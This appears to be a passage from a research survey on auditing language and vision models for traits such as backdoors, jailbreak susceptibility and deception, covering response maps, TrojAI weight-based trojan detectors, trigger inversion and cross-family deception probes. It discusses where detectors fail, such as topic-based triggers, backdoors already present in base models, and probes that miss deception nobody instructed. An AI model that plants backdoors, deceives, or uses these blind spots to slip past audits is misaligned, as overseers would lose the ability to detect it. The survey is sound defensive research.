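$$\|\hat{\psi}W - \psi\| \;\le\; \frac{c_1}{\sqrt{|\lambda_d|}}\left(\frac{c_2\,n}{\sqrt{mk}} + \frac{\Gamma}{k}\right)$$

Here $\hat{\psi}$ and $\psi$ are the estimated and true coordinates, $W$ is a rotation, $\lambda_d$ is the smallest eigenvalue kept, and $\Gamma$ is an upper bound on how much a model's answers to one question can vary. The factor $c_1$ depends on the number of axes and how unequal their eigenvalues are, and $c_2$ depends on the spread and size of the answers.

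If the number of questions is fixed, $k$ has to grow faster than $n^2$ for this bound to guarantee convergence. In a test with Google's Gemma 2 2B and two questions, the researchers' rule for 20 models required 3,782 answers to each question from each model. The error was 0.0077, below the bound of 0.0184. Applied studies usually collect one answer per question, which is enough if the auditor sets the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. Otherwise the map contains some sampling noise.

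A further condition, that the eigenvalues grow fast enough, matters more for new families. Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues show that this holds if the models fall into a fixed number of groups, with identical average answers within each group. Their example is a fixed set of pretrained models that developers keep fine-tuning. This example doesn't cover a steady arrival of new base models, and they leave the case of a growing number of groups to future work.

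Even a consistent estimate of the map may also fail to show the trait the auditor cares about. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues proved that a classifier trained on the estimated map performs as well, in the limit, as one trained on the true map. They add that their theorems don't measure how much information is lost between the models and the true map. Since the map uses average answers, a model that gives one dangerous answer in a thousand will be almost indistinguishable on it from a model that gives none.

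### The map compared with the family tree

Tamura and colleagues' lineage averaging predicts a model's score from its relatives, but the score can also be predicted from the model's neighbours on a response map. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues compared the two methods on 58 models from the family tree of AlphaMonarch-7B, a public model made by repeated merging and fine-tuning. They measured each model's toxicity by having it continue prompts from a standard test set and scoring the continuations with a separate classifier. They measured bias similarly.

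They then left out one model at a time and predicted its scores in three ways: from the average of all the other models, from the average of its parents and children, and from its nearest neighbour on the map. With enough questions, predictions from the map had the smallest error for both traits. This is good evidence that a model's answers can add predictive information beyond its known lineage, at least for traits that show in ordinary text.

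This result is much weaker evidence about models from new families, because every omitted model still had relatives in the labelled set. The map's questions, up to 2,000 of them, also came from the same test sets that defined the traits. An auditor who has already collected 2,000 continuations can measure toxicity directly by running the toxicity classifier on them. The map saves substantial time only when it works with far fewer questions.

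### Which questions separate the models

Helm, Acharyya and colleagues also fine-tuned 50 adapters for Llama-2-7B-Chat, half of them with some political material. Ten questions about politics classified the adapters about as well as 50 questions on unrelated topics. Helm, Ohata and Priebe built a theory around this difference, which they call the discriminative factorization. It splits the squared distance between two models' answers to a question $q$ into a sum:

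$$d^2_q(f,f') = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \alpha_\ell(q)\,\phi_\ell(f,f')$$

Each of the $r$ terms is a direction in which models can differ. The weight $\alpha_\ell(q)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly question $q$ brings out direction $\ell$, and $\phi_\ell(f,f')$ measures how far apart the two models are in that direction. In the example with four models, $r$ is 2. Question 1 has weight 1 in one direction, question 2 has weight 1 in the other, and all other weights are 0. Models A and B differ only in the direction that question 1 brings out, where $\phi$ is $2^2 = 4$.

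Let $\rho_\ell$ be the chance that a randomly drawn question has zero weight in direction $\ell$. In the example this is 3/4 for both directions. The chance that all $m$ questions miss direction $\ell$ is $\rho_\ell^m$, so the chance that they miss at least one direction is no more than the sum of these terms. If $\rho$ is the largest $\rho_\ell$, the theorem becomes

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; r\rho^m + \gamma(n)$$

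The last term covers having too few labelled models, and shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$, the auditor can allow half of it for each term. The number of questions is then

$$m^* = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\delta/2r)}{\ln\rho} \right\rceil$$

For $r=1$, $\rho=0.7$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is $\ln(0.025)/\ln(0.7) = 10.3$, which rounds up to 11 questions. Five directions instead of one would require only 15 questions, while one direction with $\rho=0.9$ would require 36, so finding relevant questions usually matters more than the number of directions.

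"Failure" here means that even the best classifier on the map does no better than a coin toss, so 11 questions make it 95% likely only that some classifier beats chance, provided there are enough labelled models. A second theorem uses a stricter standard, an error within a small margin of the lowest any classifier could achieve. It requires an embedding that never gives two different answers the same numbers. Real embedding models don't quite satisfy this, although Helm, Ohata and Priebe consider them close enough in practice.

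Both theorems also assume that half of all models have the property. If the property is rare, a classifier with an error rate just below 50% is worthless, because labeling every model as lacking the property would produce far fewer errors.

More questions can't make up for a shortage of labelled models. In one simulation, Helm, Ohata and Priebe gave each model ten yes-or-no characteristics, and its label depended on all ten. There were 1,024 possible combinations but only 100 models, and the chance of failure stayed near one half no matter how many questions were used.

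#### Finding useful questions without labels

An auditor rarely knows in advance which questions have non-zero weights. Helm, Ohata and Priebe estimate the weights from a table with a row for each question and a column for each pair of models. Each entry is the squared distance between the two models' answers to that question. They use a singular value decomposition, which breaks a table into its strongest patterns, to estimate $r$ and each question's weight. They then sort the questions into a group with weights near zero and a group with larger weights.

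This procedure never uses the labels. When there is one direction, it essentially selects the questions on which the models differ most. That works well if the trait is the main thing that varies between models. In a collection from many developers, the largest differences may be unrelated to the trait, and the procedure would then probably select questions that reveal those differences instead.

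### Three audits of single base models

Helm, Ohata and Priebe tested the theory on three audits. The first used the 100 Qwen adapters described earlier. Political text made up between 10% and 100% of the training data for the sensitive half of the adapters.

For the second, they wrote 100 system prompts for a Mistral model, each describing an adviser with a particular specialty and audience. Fifty included a sentence instructing the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches. The auditor had to detect this bias by asking for ordinary advice, such as what to consider when choosing a multivitamin.

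The third audit covered 120 versions of a customer-service chatbot for a fictional company. Half could retrieve only public documents, and the other half could also retrieve restricted financial or personnel files. The auditor asked about topics such as acquisition targets and salary bands.

The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on a randomly chosen 30% of the models. The questions came from a set the researchers designed to reveal the trait.

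| Audit | 1 question | 10 questions | 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political training data | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Biased system prompt | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Restricted documents | 83% | 99% | 100% |

Guessing would score 50% in each case. The results don't depend much on the classifier, except in the system-prompt audit, where a linear classifier scored 100% with 100 questions and nearest neighbours scored 85%.

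Sorting the questions without labels was less accurate. It matched the researchers' division into relevant and irrelevant questions about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. With another embedding model, agreement on the system-prompt questions fell to chance. The estimated number of directions was one in all three audits, even though the chatbot audit had two kinds of restricted document.

Each audit compares variants of a single base model. Finding one direction is to be expected when the models are otherwise nearly identical, and Helm, Ohata and Priebe explain it as a small modification to a shared base. The design also almost guarantees that the theorems' assumption of a single population holds, because the researchers made all the variants of each model in the same way and split them at random. The audits support using a map to check many deployments of one known model, which a company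 running 120 chatbots would need to do.

### Predicting jailbreak success across 79 models

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a wider test in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*. They sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models and dropped three models because of repeated errors. They give the number of companies behind the models as both 20 and 24, and their list of all 82 models includes 24 companies.

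Most of the prompts were the final messages of longer jailbreak attempts, and 254 were harmless requests with similar wording. A keyword judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of 30 refusal phrases and was at least ten characters long. The researchers computed each model's attack success rate over the full set of prompts. (Taken literally, this includes the harmless ones, so an ordinary helpful answer to one of those would count as a successful attack.)

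They then made 200 random splits into 50 training models and 29 test models. For each test model, they predicted the full success rate from a small random sample of prompts. Direct sampling simply takes the success rate on the sample. The map predicts the rate from the model's position among the training models. The combined method is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat{y} = \alpha\,\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_{\text{map}}$$

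Cross-validation on the training models sets $\alpha$, the weight on the observed success rate. With the keyword judge, $\alpha$ averaged 11% for one prompt and 73% for 50. If the map predicts a success rate of 40% and the auditor tries one attack that succeeds, the combined estimate at these average weights is $0.11 \times 100\% + 0.89 \times 40\%$, or 46.6%. If the auditor tries 50 attacks and 30 succeed, the estimate is $0.73 \times 60\% + 0.27 \times 40\%$, or 54.6%.

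The table shows, in percentage points, how much each method reduced the average error compared with direct sampling. A negative number means the method did worse.

| Method | 5 prompts | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | +3.1 | −0.6 | −4.7 |
| Map combined with sampling | +4.9 | +2.2 | +0.2 |

The map alone beat direct sampling at 5 prompts but not at 10 or 50. Sampling error shrinks quickly as prompts are added. For a model with a 50% success rate, the standard error falls from 22 percentage points with 5 prompts to 7 with 50. The map's error shrinks more slowly, because extra prompts locate the model more precisely but don't remove the real differences between neighbours. By 50 prompts, the map adds almost nothing to a direct test of the success rate.

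*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) reports similar savings for ordinary benchmark scores, where map-based methods needed substantially fewer questions to reach the same average error as the alternatives.

#### Ranking the most susceptible models

Helm, Liu and Yang also tested whether these methods could identify the quarter of models with the highest success rates. They ranked the models from highest to lowest predicted susceptibility and scored the rankings by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. At any point down the ranking, precision is the share of models so far that belong in the top quarter, and recall is the share of all top-quarter models that have appeared so far. AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall.

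For example, suppose two of eight models are susceptible and they rank first and third on the list. Precision is 1 at the first susceptible model and 2/3 at the second, so the AUPRC is about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the base rate, which is 0.25 here.

With 50 prompts and the keyword judge, the map alone scored 0.87 and the combined method scored 0.94, the study's headline result. But at 50 prompts, the combined method gives most of the weight to direct sampling.

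The map looks better against direct sampling when a language model judges the answers. With 5, 10 and 50 prompts, the map scored 0.59, 0.68 and 0.79, compared with 0.41, 0.51 and 0.76 for direct sampling. One likely reason is that this judge was much stricter, with an average attack success rate of 22.4%, compared with 50.9% under the keyword judge. At a 22.4% success rate, all five attacks in a five-prompt sample fail 28% of the time, so direct sampling leaves many models tied at zero. The two judges still ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87.

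#### Why the random splits matter

A random split usually puts some of a test model's siblings (other models from the same provider) in the training set. Of the 82 models on the list, 70 share a provider with at least one other. If a provider has only two models in the pool and one is in the test set, the other has a 64% chance (50/78) of being in the training set. Google and OpenAI have 11 and 12 models on the list, so a test model from either almost certainly has at least one sibling in the training set. Some siblings are very similar, such as the three versions of GPT-4o on the list. The AUPRC figures are therefore not evidence of performance on new families.

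Helm, Liu and Yang included a same-provider baseline that uses no prompts. It predicts a model's success rate as the average for training models from the same provider, or for all training models if that provider has none. The combined method matched or beat this baseline with two or more prompts, so knowing a model's provider helped about as much as placing a couple of its answers on a map.

The map may work partly by identifying a model's developer. A developer's models often share a recognisable style, and if they also have similar safeguards, a classifier can predict the jailbreak success rate from the style. This explanation fits well with Helm, Liu and Yang's finding that maps built from only the harmless prompts predicted jailbreak success about as accurately as those built from a typical harmful category. Yet in Al Hasan and Biswas' audit, refusals of harmless prompts had almost no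 correlation with harmful compliance. Helm, Liu and Yang interpret their own finding differently, as a sign that the map captures a model's general posture towards requests.

Some evidence suggests that the map captures more than each model's provider. Predictions from it beat the same-provider baseline for most categories of prompt. The researchers also looked for the sample refusal that best protected each of 23 models when placed before a prompt, then tested these refusals on other models. Using the refusal from the nearest model on the map reduced attack success by about two percentage points more than using one from a model by the same provider (p = 0.03).

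The clusters on the map also mix models from different companies. One group of 12 includes OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, Qwen3-14B and a Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Most of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. But the researchers limited answers to 512 tokens and counted empty answers as refusals. A reasoning model that used all 512 tokens before replying would appear both safe and similar to other reasoning models. It's unclear how often this happened, if at all.

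In a second experiment, Helm, Liu and Yang ran Google's Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, and its attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. An auditor's label for a model may therefore hold only for the system prompt used in the test, and two related models with different system prompts may differ more than two unrelated ones. The combined method's AUPRC was 0.62 with 5 prompts and 0.86 with 50.

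### One group of researchers

Hayden Helm or Carey Priebe is an author of each of these six papers on response maps. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) grew out of discussions in the EvalEval Coalition, a wider group working on AI evaluation, but it acknowledges the same grant from the US defence research agency DARPA as the audit and jailbreak papers. No outside team seems to have repeated either study.

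The most useful check would be to test the map on unfamiliar providers by splitting the models by provider instead of at random and rerunning the analysis. This would require no new data, because Helm, Liu and Yang already have all 79 models' answers to all 2,622 prompts.

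## Predicting a trait from a model's weights and activations

A response map can't show a backdoor if none of the auditor's questions contains the trigger. The backdoor must still be stored in the weights, so an auditor who has access to them can look for it there. The usual method is to collect many models, some clean and some deliberately poisoned, and train a classifier to tell them apart.

Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models trained by the TrojAI test team, about half of them with backdoors ("trojans" in the report). The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with nine billion parameters. The programme ran a series of competitive rounds, each with its own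 task, to which research teams submitted detectors.

### A linear detector

One of the simplest successful detectors treats every weight as a feature. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, flattened all the weights of model $i$ into one long list $\mathcal{T}^i$ and estimated the probability of a backdoor with logistic regression:

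$$\hat{y}^i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W^\top \mathcal{T}^i + b)}}$$

Training chooses the coefficients $W$ and the constant $b$ so that poisoned models get high probabilities and clean models get low ones. A model may have tens of millions of weights, but the researchers had at most a few hundred models per round, so most of the work is choosing which weights to use.

In most rounds, all the models of one architecture were fine-tunes of the same public model. Huster and colleagues first subtracted that public model's weights from each fine-tune's, leaving only the changes made by fine-tuning. They also divided each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's) by its standard deviation, so that no tensor counted for more just because its values were larger.

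Next, they trained a small classifier on each tensor separately and kept the 25 tensors that best predicted the labels of held-out training models. Without this step, an embedding table with 20 million weights could crowd out a small but informative layer.

They then scored each remaining weight by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model has a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose a weight is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in three poisoned models and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in three clean ones. The poisoned value is higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. A useless weight has an AUC near 0.5, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The researchers kept the 1,000 weights whose AUC was furthest from 0.5 and fitted the final classifier on those.

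AUC also measures how well a finished detector ranks models. The table compares the linear detector's AUC on hidden test models with that of the best competing entry in each round.

| Round and task | Training models | Linear detector | Best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13, object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
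| 14, reinforcement learning | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These results are impressive for a method that never runs the model. Huster and colleagues also used the same procedure in every round, while their competitors tailored theirs. But the method failed completely in round 13. Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in distribution and triggers between the training and test models. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain it, because the detector scored 0.97 in round 15, which had equally few models per architecture.

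The method generally needs about 50 labelled models of each architecture. Part of the reason may be that, with fewer models, more irrelevant weights separate clean models from poisoned ones by chance. With ten models in each group, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of separating the groups perfectly, so more than 200 such weights would do so in a model with 20 million weights. With 25 models in each group, practically none would.

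It's also unclear why some weights help identify poisoned models. In round 11, the average weight sizes of clean and poisoned models overlapped too much to tell the two apart, even though one might expect a poisoned model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet a random forest given the size of each tensor separately classified 64% of held-out models correctly. Huster and colleagues admit that they have no strong justification for why these features work, so it's hard to predict whether the features would work in another family.

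### Different shapes and shuffled neurons

Huster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each architecture, because each coefficient applies to a weight at a specific position, and a network with different layers has no corresponding weight. They could leave out a few tensors whose sizes differed, such as the final layers of models with different numbers of classes, but the rest had to match. An auditor therefore has no trained detector for a model with a new architecture.

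Matching weight shapes also don't guarantee that a classifier will transfer between models, because the same network can have its neurons in a different order. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The first neuron multiplies a positive input $x$ by 2 and the second multiplies it by 5. The output layer multiplies these results by 3 and 1 and adds them, giving $2\cdot3x + 5\cdot1x = 11x$. Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the output, but it changes the list of weights from (2, 5, 3, 1) to (5, 2, 1, 3). A layer with 512 neurons has more than $10^{1,100}$ equivalent orders, and training from random starting weights is as likely to produce one as another.

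Sorting each tensor removes this problem, because both versions of the small network become (2, 5) and (1, 3). But sorting keeps all the values and discards how they are paired, so a network that pairs 2 with 1 and 5 with 3, whose output is $17x$, also becomes (2, 5) and (1, 3).

Huster and colleagues measured the effect of sorting using two sets of models. The models from round 11 were fine-tuned from common pretrained models. The others came from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate 2022 competition, and started from random weights. The figures are AUCs.

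| Models | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, GTSRB | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | Pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Vision transformer, round 11 | Pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

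Models that share a pretrained ancestor mostly keep its neuron order, so sorting the neurons discards useful information. Sorting doesn't discard this information in unrelated models, because they have no common order. A detector that compares unsorted weights probably works best on models with a common ancestor, but an auditor could already use lineage to predict the trait in those models.

Sorted tensors must still have the same length. To compare networks of different shapes, a detector needs summaries of fixed size, such as the mean, the variance or a histogram of each layer's weights. A team at SRI International, whose work Reese and colleagues describe, derived what such summaries can contain. A general second-order function of $N$ weights has $N^2+N+1$ coefficients. If the function must give the same result for every order of the weights, it reduces to

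$$f(x) = a + b\sum_i x_i + c\sum_i x_i^2 + d\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big)^2$$

This has four coefficients, however many weights there are. The sum and the sum of squares contain the same information as the mean and variance, so a detector that uses any further information about the weights has to include higher-order terms or treat the rows and columns of a weight matrix separately.

The SRI team built neural networks with this symmetry. One version takes a 100-bin histogram of the weights and eigenvalues in each layer and also ignores the order of the layers, which the team hoped would help it generalise to unseen architectures. Its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 over five rounds. On a round of small PDF malware classifiers, a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the histograms, but it ran out of memory on larger networks. The team acknowledges that ignoring layer order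 is a strong assumption and may have hurt performance. The scores come from each round's own test models, so they don't show whether the histogram version generalises to unseen architectures.

### Hidden test models from the same population

Teams in TrojAI had to submit each detector as a self-contained program to the US standards agency NIST, whose server ran it without internet access on models the team had never seen. This prevented anyone from examining the test models by hand. NIST also kept a separate holdout set of models to check whether teams were gradually fitting their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

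In round 4, the test team found some detectors that did much better on the public training models than on the hidden ones. They didn't find that detectors did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have inflated the scores.

But the hidden test models were usually of the same kind as the training models. NIST's description of round 2, *image-classification-aug2020*, says the test models came from "an identical generating distribution" to the training models. A high score in that round is therefore evidence only about models from that distribution.

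### Running detectors on other rounds

Reese and colleagues also report an experiment closer to this harder case. The test team took detectors submitted to image-classification rounds 2, 3 and 4 and ran each on models from all three rounds. Many detectors did poorly even on models from their own round. The table summarises the report's verdicts on the better teams.

| Team and round of submission | On round 2 | On round 3 | On round 4 |
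|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 2 | Good | Slight generalisation | Poor |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 2 | Good | Slight generalisation | Slight generalisation |
| ARM-UCSD, round 3 | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 3 | Good for several entries | Good | No entry did well |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, round 4 | Not good | Not good | Good |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, round 4 | Good for some entries | Reasonable for some entries | Good |

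In round 3, TrinitySRITrojAI did slightly worse than ARM-UCSD on that round's data and slightly better on data from other rounds. Reese and colleagues count Perspecta-PurdueRutgers' progress as a success for the programme because the team's later entries generalised more broadly.

That progress is less encouraging for an auditor with a new model. The later entries did well on older rounds, but the labelled models from those rounds were already public, so the team could have used them to develop its detector. Only the tests on later rounds resemble the auditor's problem, and on those tests these teams' detectors generalised a little at best.

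#### What changed between the rounds

New architectures can't explain the losses between rounds 2 and 3. Round 2 used more than 20 image architectures, including ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, round 3 had the same design except for adversarial training, which exposes a model to deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool. The round 2 labels may also have been less reliable, since TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) mentions concerns about false positives in that round's data.

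The organisers named triggers as the major change in round 4. *Round4 Is Now Live* (TrojAI, 2020) announced that triggers would be subtler, that one model could contain several, and that some would work only under certain conditions. For example, a coloured shape might change the model's answer only on one type of traffic sign, or only in one corner of the sign. The models were still adversarially trained, and NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* records that they had a variety of architectures. Differences in architecture may have contributed to the losses in round 4.

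The experiment shows that detectors can fail when the training method or trigger changes, even on architectures included in their training data. A new model family could combine both changes with an unfamiliar architecture.

A detector can sometimes work on a trigger it wasn't trained on, though. Huster and colleagues trained 400 networks on pictures of clothing, using two triggers. They trained their detector on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other. For both architectures, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorted weights and between 0.45 and 0.63 without sorting. However, the networks were tiny, and only the trigger differed between the training and test models.

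#### Lost ranking or lost calibration?

The cross-round experiment scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct label. Always answering 50% scores 0.69, and TrojAI considered a round beaten when a detector reached half that score. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of being poisoned scores 2.30 on it, and one that gives it 99% scores 4.61, so a few confident mistakes can give a poor score to a detector that ranks most models correctly.

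Reese and colleagues say that the early detectors were often accurate but badly calibrated, and that teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. For this reason, the programme later made AUC, which measures only ranking, its main measure. Some of the detectors that did poorly on other rounds may still have ranked the models fairly well. An auditor could recalibrate such a detector with a few labelled models from the new family, but could not fix one whose ranking had failed. In Huster and colleagues' round 13, both ranking and calibration failed, with an AUC of 0.52 and a cross-entropy of 1.14, far worse than always answering 50% would give.

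### Reference models, model size and new domains

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models for which the auditor has reference models. Fine-tunes of a known source were much easier to check than models trained from scratch, because a detector could compare each fine-tune with its source. All of TrojAI's language-model rounds used fine-tunes, since pretraining even a small language model was too expensive.

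For a new family, this advantage depends on having a clean base model. If a developer publishes both a base and a chat version, an auditor can subtract one from the other and look for a backdoor introduced during fine-tuning. But if the backdoor was already in the base model, both versions probably contain it, and subtraction may remove most of the evidence.

Backdoors appear to be harder to detect in larger models. A team at the International Computer Science Institute trained classifiers on simple weight statistics, such as means, norms and eigenvalues. The classifiers became less accurate as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. One explanation is that a large network has spare capacity, which lets many tiny changes add up to a backdoor without any one of them being noticeable. The team cautions that larger models also produce more features, which require more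 training examples, and that different architectures aren't strictly comparable.

TrojAI's two detection rounds for language models provided 12 and 11 training models, far fewer than the 50 that Huster and colleagues' method requires. Getting 50 examples for a new large model would require fine-tuning 50 copies of it and poisoning about half.

Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt to new domains. Huster and colleagues used one procedure for images, text and reinforcement learning, but they trained a new classifier on each round's labelled models. Their work shows that the same procedure can work in several domains, but not that a classifier trained in one domain will work in another.

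### Mapping where a detector works

TrojAI's test team also studied which kinds of model each detector handles well. They selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5, an AUC of at least 0.85, and results for more than half of the models in the round. For each detector, they trained a decision tree to predict its performance from known facts about the models, such as their triggers. They then used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, to estimate how much each fact affected the detector's accuracy.

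An auditor could use such a map to check whether a new model lies inside the region where a detector is reliable. But the region is very sparsely sampled. In round 4, the facts the team could control allowed about 900 million combinations, but the team had about 300 models to analyse, or 0.00003% of that number. Training one of these image models took five to ten hours on a powerful GPU.

The conclusions may also depend on the method of analysis. Before using decision trees, the team looked for important facts with a technique similar to principal component analysis, and the trees didn't reproduce those findings. A tree fitted to only about 20 architectures also can't predict how a detector will perform on another one.

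### Searching the suspect model for a trigger

Trigger inversion avoids much of this difficulty because it examines the suspect model itself. The auditor searches for a small change to the input that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. For an image classifier, a simple version looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{loss}\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\|\delta\|$$

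where $f$ is the suspect model, the $x_i$ are clean images and $t$ is a possible target class. The first term is small when the change makes the model answer $t$ on most images, and the second keeps the change small. The auditor repeats the search for every class. If nine classes each require a change to about 900 pixels and the tenth requires only 20, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

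An auditor who uses trigger inversion may still need labelled models to decide how small a change is suspicious, but doesn't have to match the suspect's weights with those of other models. A successful search produces a trigger that the auditor can test, which is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew, although it needs much more computation than weight analysis. In round 13, where the linear detector was no better than chance, Huster and colleagues report that the only entry with an AUC above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion.

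A search for backdoor triggers can wrongly flag a clean model. The model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an input that exploits the shortcut can look like a trigger. Reese and colleagues say that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, often because detectors flagged ordinary classification errors as backdoors.

The search can also miss a backdoor if it looks for the wrong kind of trigger. Some TrojAI models responded to a colour filter over the whole image, which a search for a compact patch may not find. Searching for triggers in text is harder still, because an auditor can adjust a pixel gradually but can only swap one token for another. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work in which Grimes and colleagues planted backdoors that respond to a topic, such as computer science, so there is no fixed phrase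 to recover. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models.

#### An outlier inside the model

A much cheaper check compares parts of the suspect model with one another. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked at the last layer of image classifiers, which has one row of weights per class. Poisoned training images come from every class but all have the target's label. Training therefore pushes the target's row towards features of every class, and its average weight rises. The researchers measured how far the highest row average stands out:

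$$Q = \frac{\text{highest} - \text{second highest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Suppose seven of eight classes have averages between 0.01 and 0.03 and the eighth has an average of 0.07. Then $Q = 0.04/0.06 = 0.67$. For eight classes, standard statistical tables give 0.468 as the threshold for identifying an outlier with 90% confidence, so the auditor needs no other models.

Fields and colleagues tested this on 676 TrojAI models with diverse architectures. For triggers made of small coloured shapes, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For colour filters, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% with 9% of clean models flagged, but its table gives a miss rate of 16.3% at the same false positive rate. Both sets of results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers report thresholds that suited the models they were testing.

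This is encouraging evidence that one rule can work across architectures, but it relies on Fields and colleagues' assumption that the trigger works on images of every class. A trigger that affects only one class, like some of those in round 4, should raise the target's row much less.

### Moving an activation probe to another family

A linear activation probe is a direction $w$ in the space of a model's internal states. It scores a text by computing $w^\top h$, where $h$ is the model's state at a chosen layer. A probe trained on one model family usually can't be applied directly to another, because their states have different lengths. Qwen2.5-1.5B represents each token with 1,536 numbers and Phi-3-mini with 3,072, so $w^\top h$ is undefined if $w$ comes from one and $h$ from the other.

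Equal lengths wouldn't solve the problem, because each model learns its own arrangement of directions. Suppose model A's state for a text is (0.8, 0.6) and the probe is (1, 0), which gives a score of 0.8. Model B represents everything the same way except that its space is rotated by 90 degrees, so its state is (−0.6, 0.8). The probe gives model B a score of −0.6, although both models represent the text equally well.

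The most reliable solution is to train a new probe on the new model. The auditor has to run the model on texts for which its behaviour is known and find the best layer again. This is fairly easy for lying, because the auditor can instruct the model to answer some questions falsely. If the property is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the auditor has no examples of the behaviour and would have to plant backdoors in copies of the model.

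Alternatively, the auditor can align the two models' spaces by running both models on the same ordinary texts and fitting a matrix $R$ that maps the new model's states to the old model's, minimising $\sum_i \|R\,h_{\text{new}}(x_i) - h_{\text{old}}(x_i)\|^2$. The old probe then scores $R\,h_{\text{new}}$. This needs no labels from the new model, but mapping Phi-3-mini's states to Qwen's requires fitting about 4.7 million numbers, and a good fit on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee that $R$ maps the direction for lying correctly.

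*Rift* (2026) uses a simpler form of alignment. It describes every state by its similarity to the states that the same model produces for 48 neutral texts, called anchors:

$$r_j(x) = \frac{h(x)^\top h(a_j)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_j)\|}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,48$$

The result is always a list of 48 numbers, whatever the size of the model, and rotating the space doesn't change it. In the example above, if one anchor is at (1, 0) in model A and therefore at (0, 1) in model B, the similarity is 0.8 in both. The method still assumes that different models place a text in roughly the same relation to the anchors.

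In one study, researchers collected honest and false answers about 24 facts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and recorded the hidden states from a layer 65% of the way through each model. They report that a linear probe trained on one family detected lies in another, even when they also changed how they got the models to lie. Such tests across families are rare, but this one covers only three small models and a few simple facts.

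It's also uncertain what such a probe detects. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examined probes on a dataset in which system prompts told models to deceive. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. A probe on a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.998 when the model had lied and 0.999 when it had answered correctly. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes were evidently detecting the effect of the instruction, whether or not the model lied. A probe could transfer between families because it detects this effect, and still miss a model that deceives without being told to.

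Even within one model, a probe may not transfer from one kind of deception to another. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three held-out deception datasets. The probes relied heavily on surface features of their training texts. Restricting them to a few well-chosen directions brought their performance close to that of probes trained on the test datasets.

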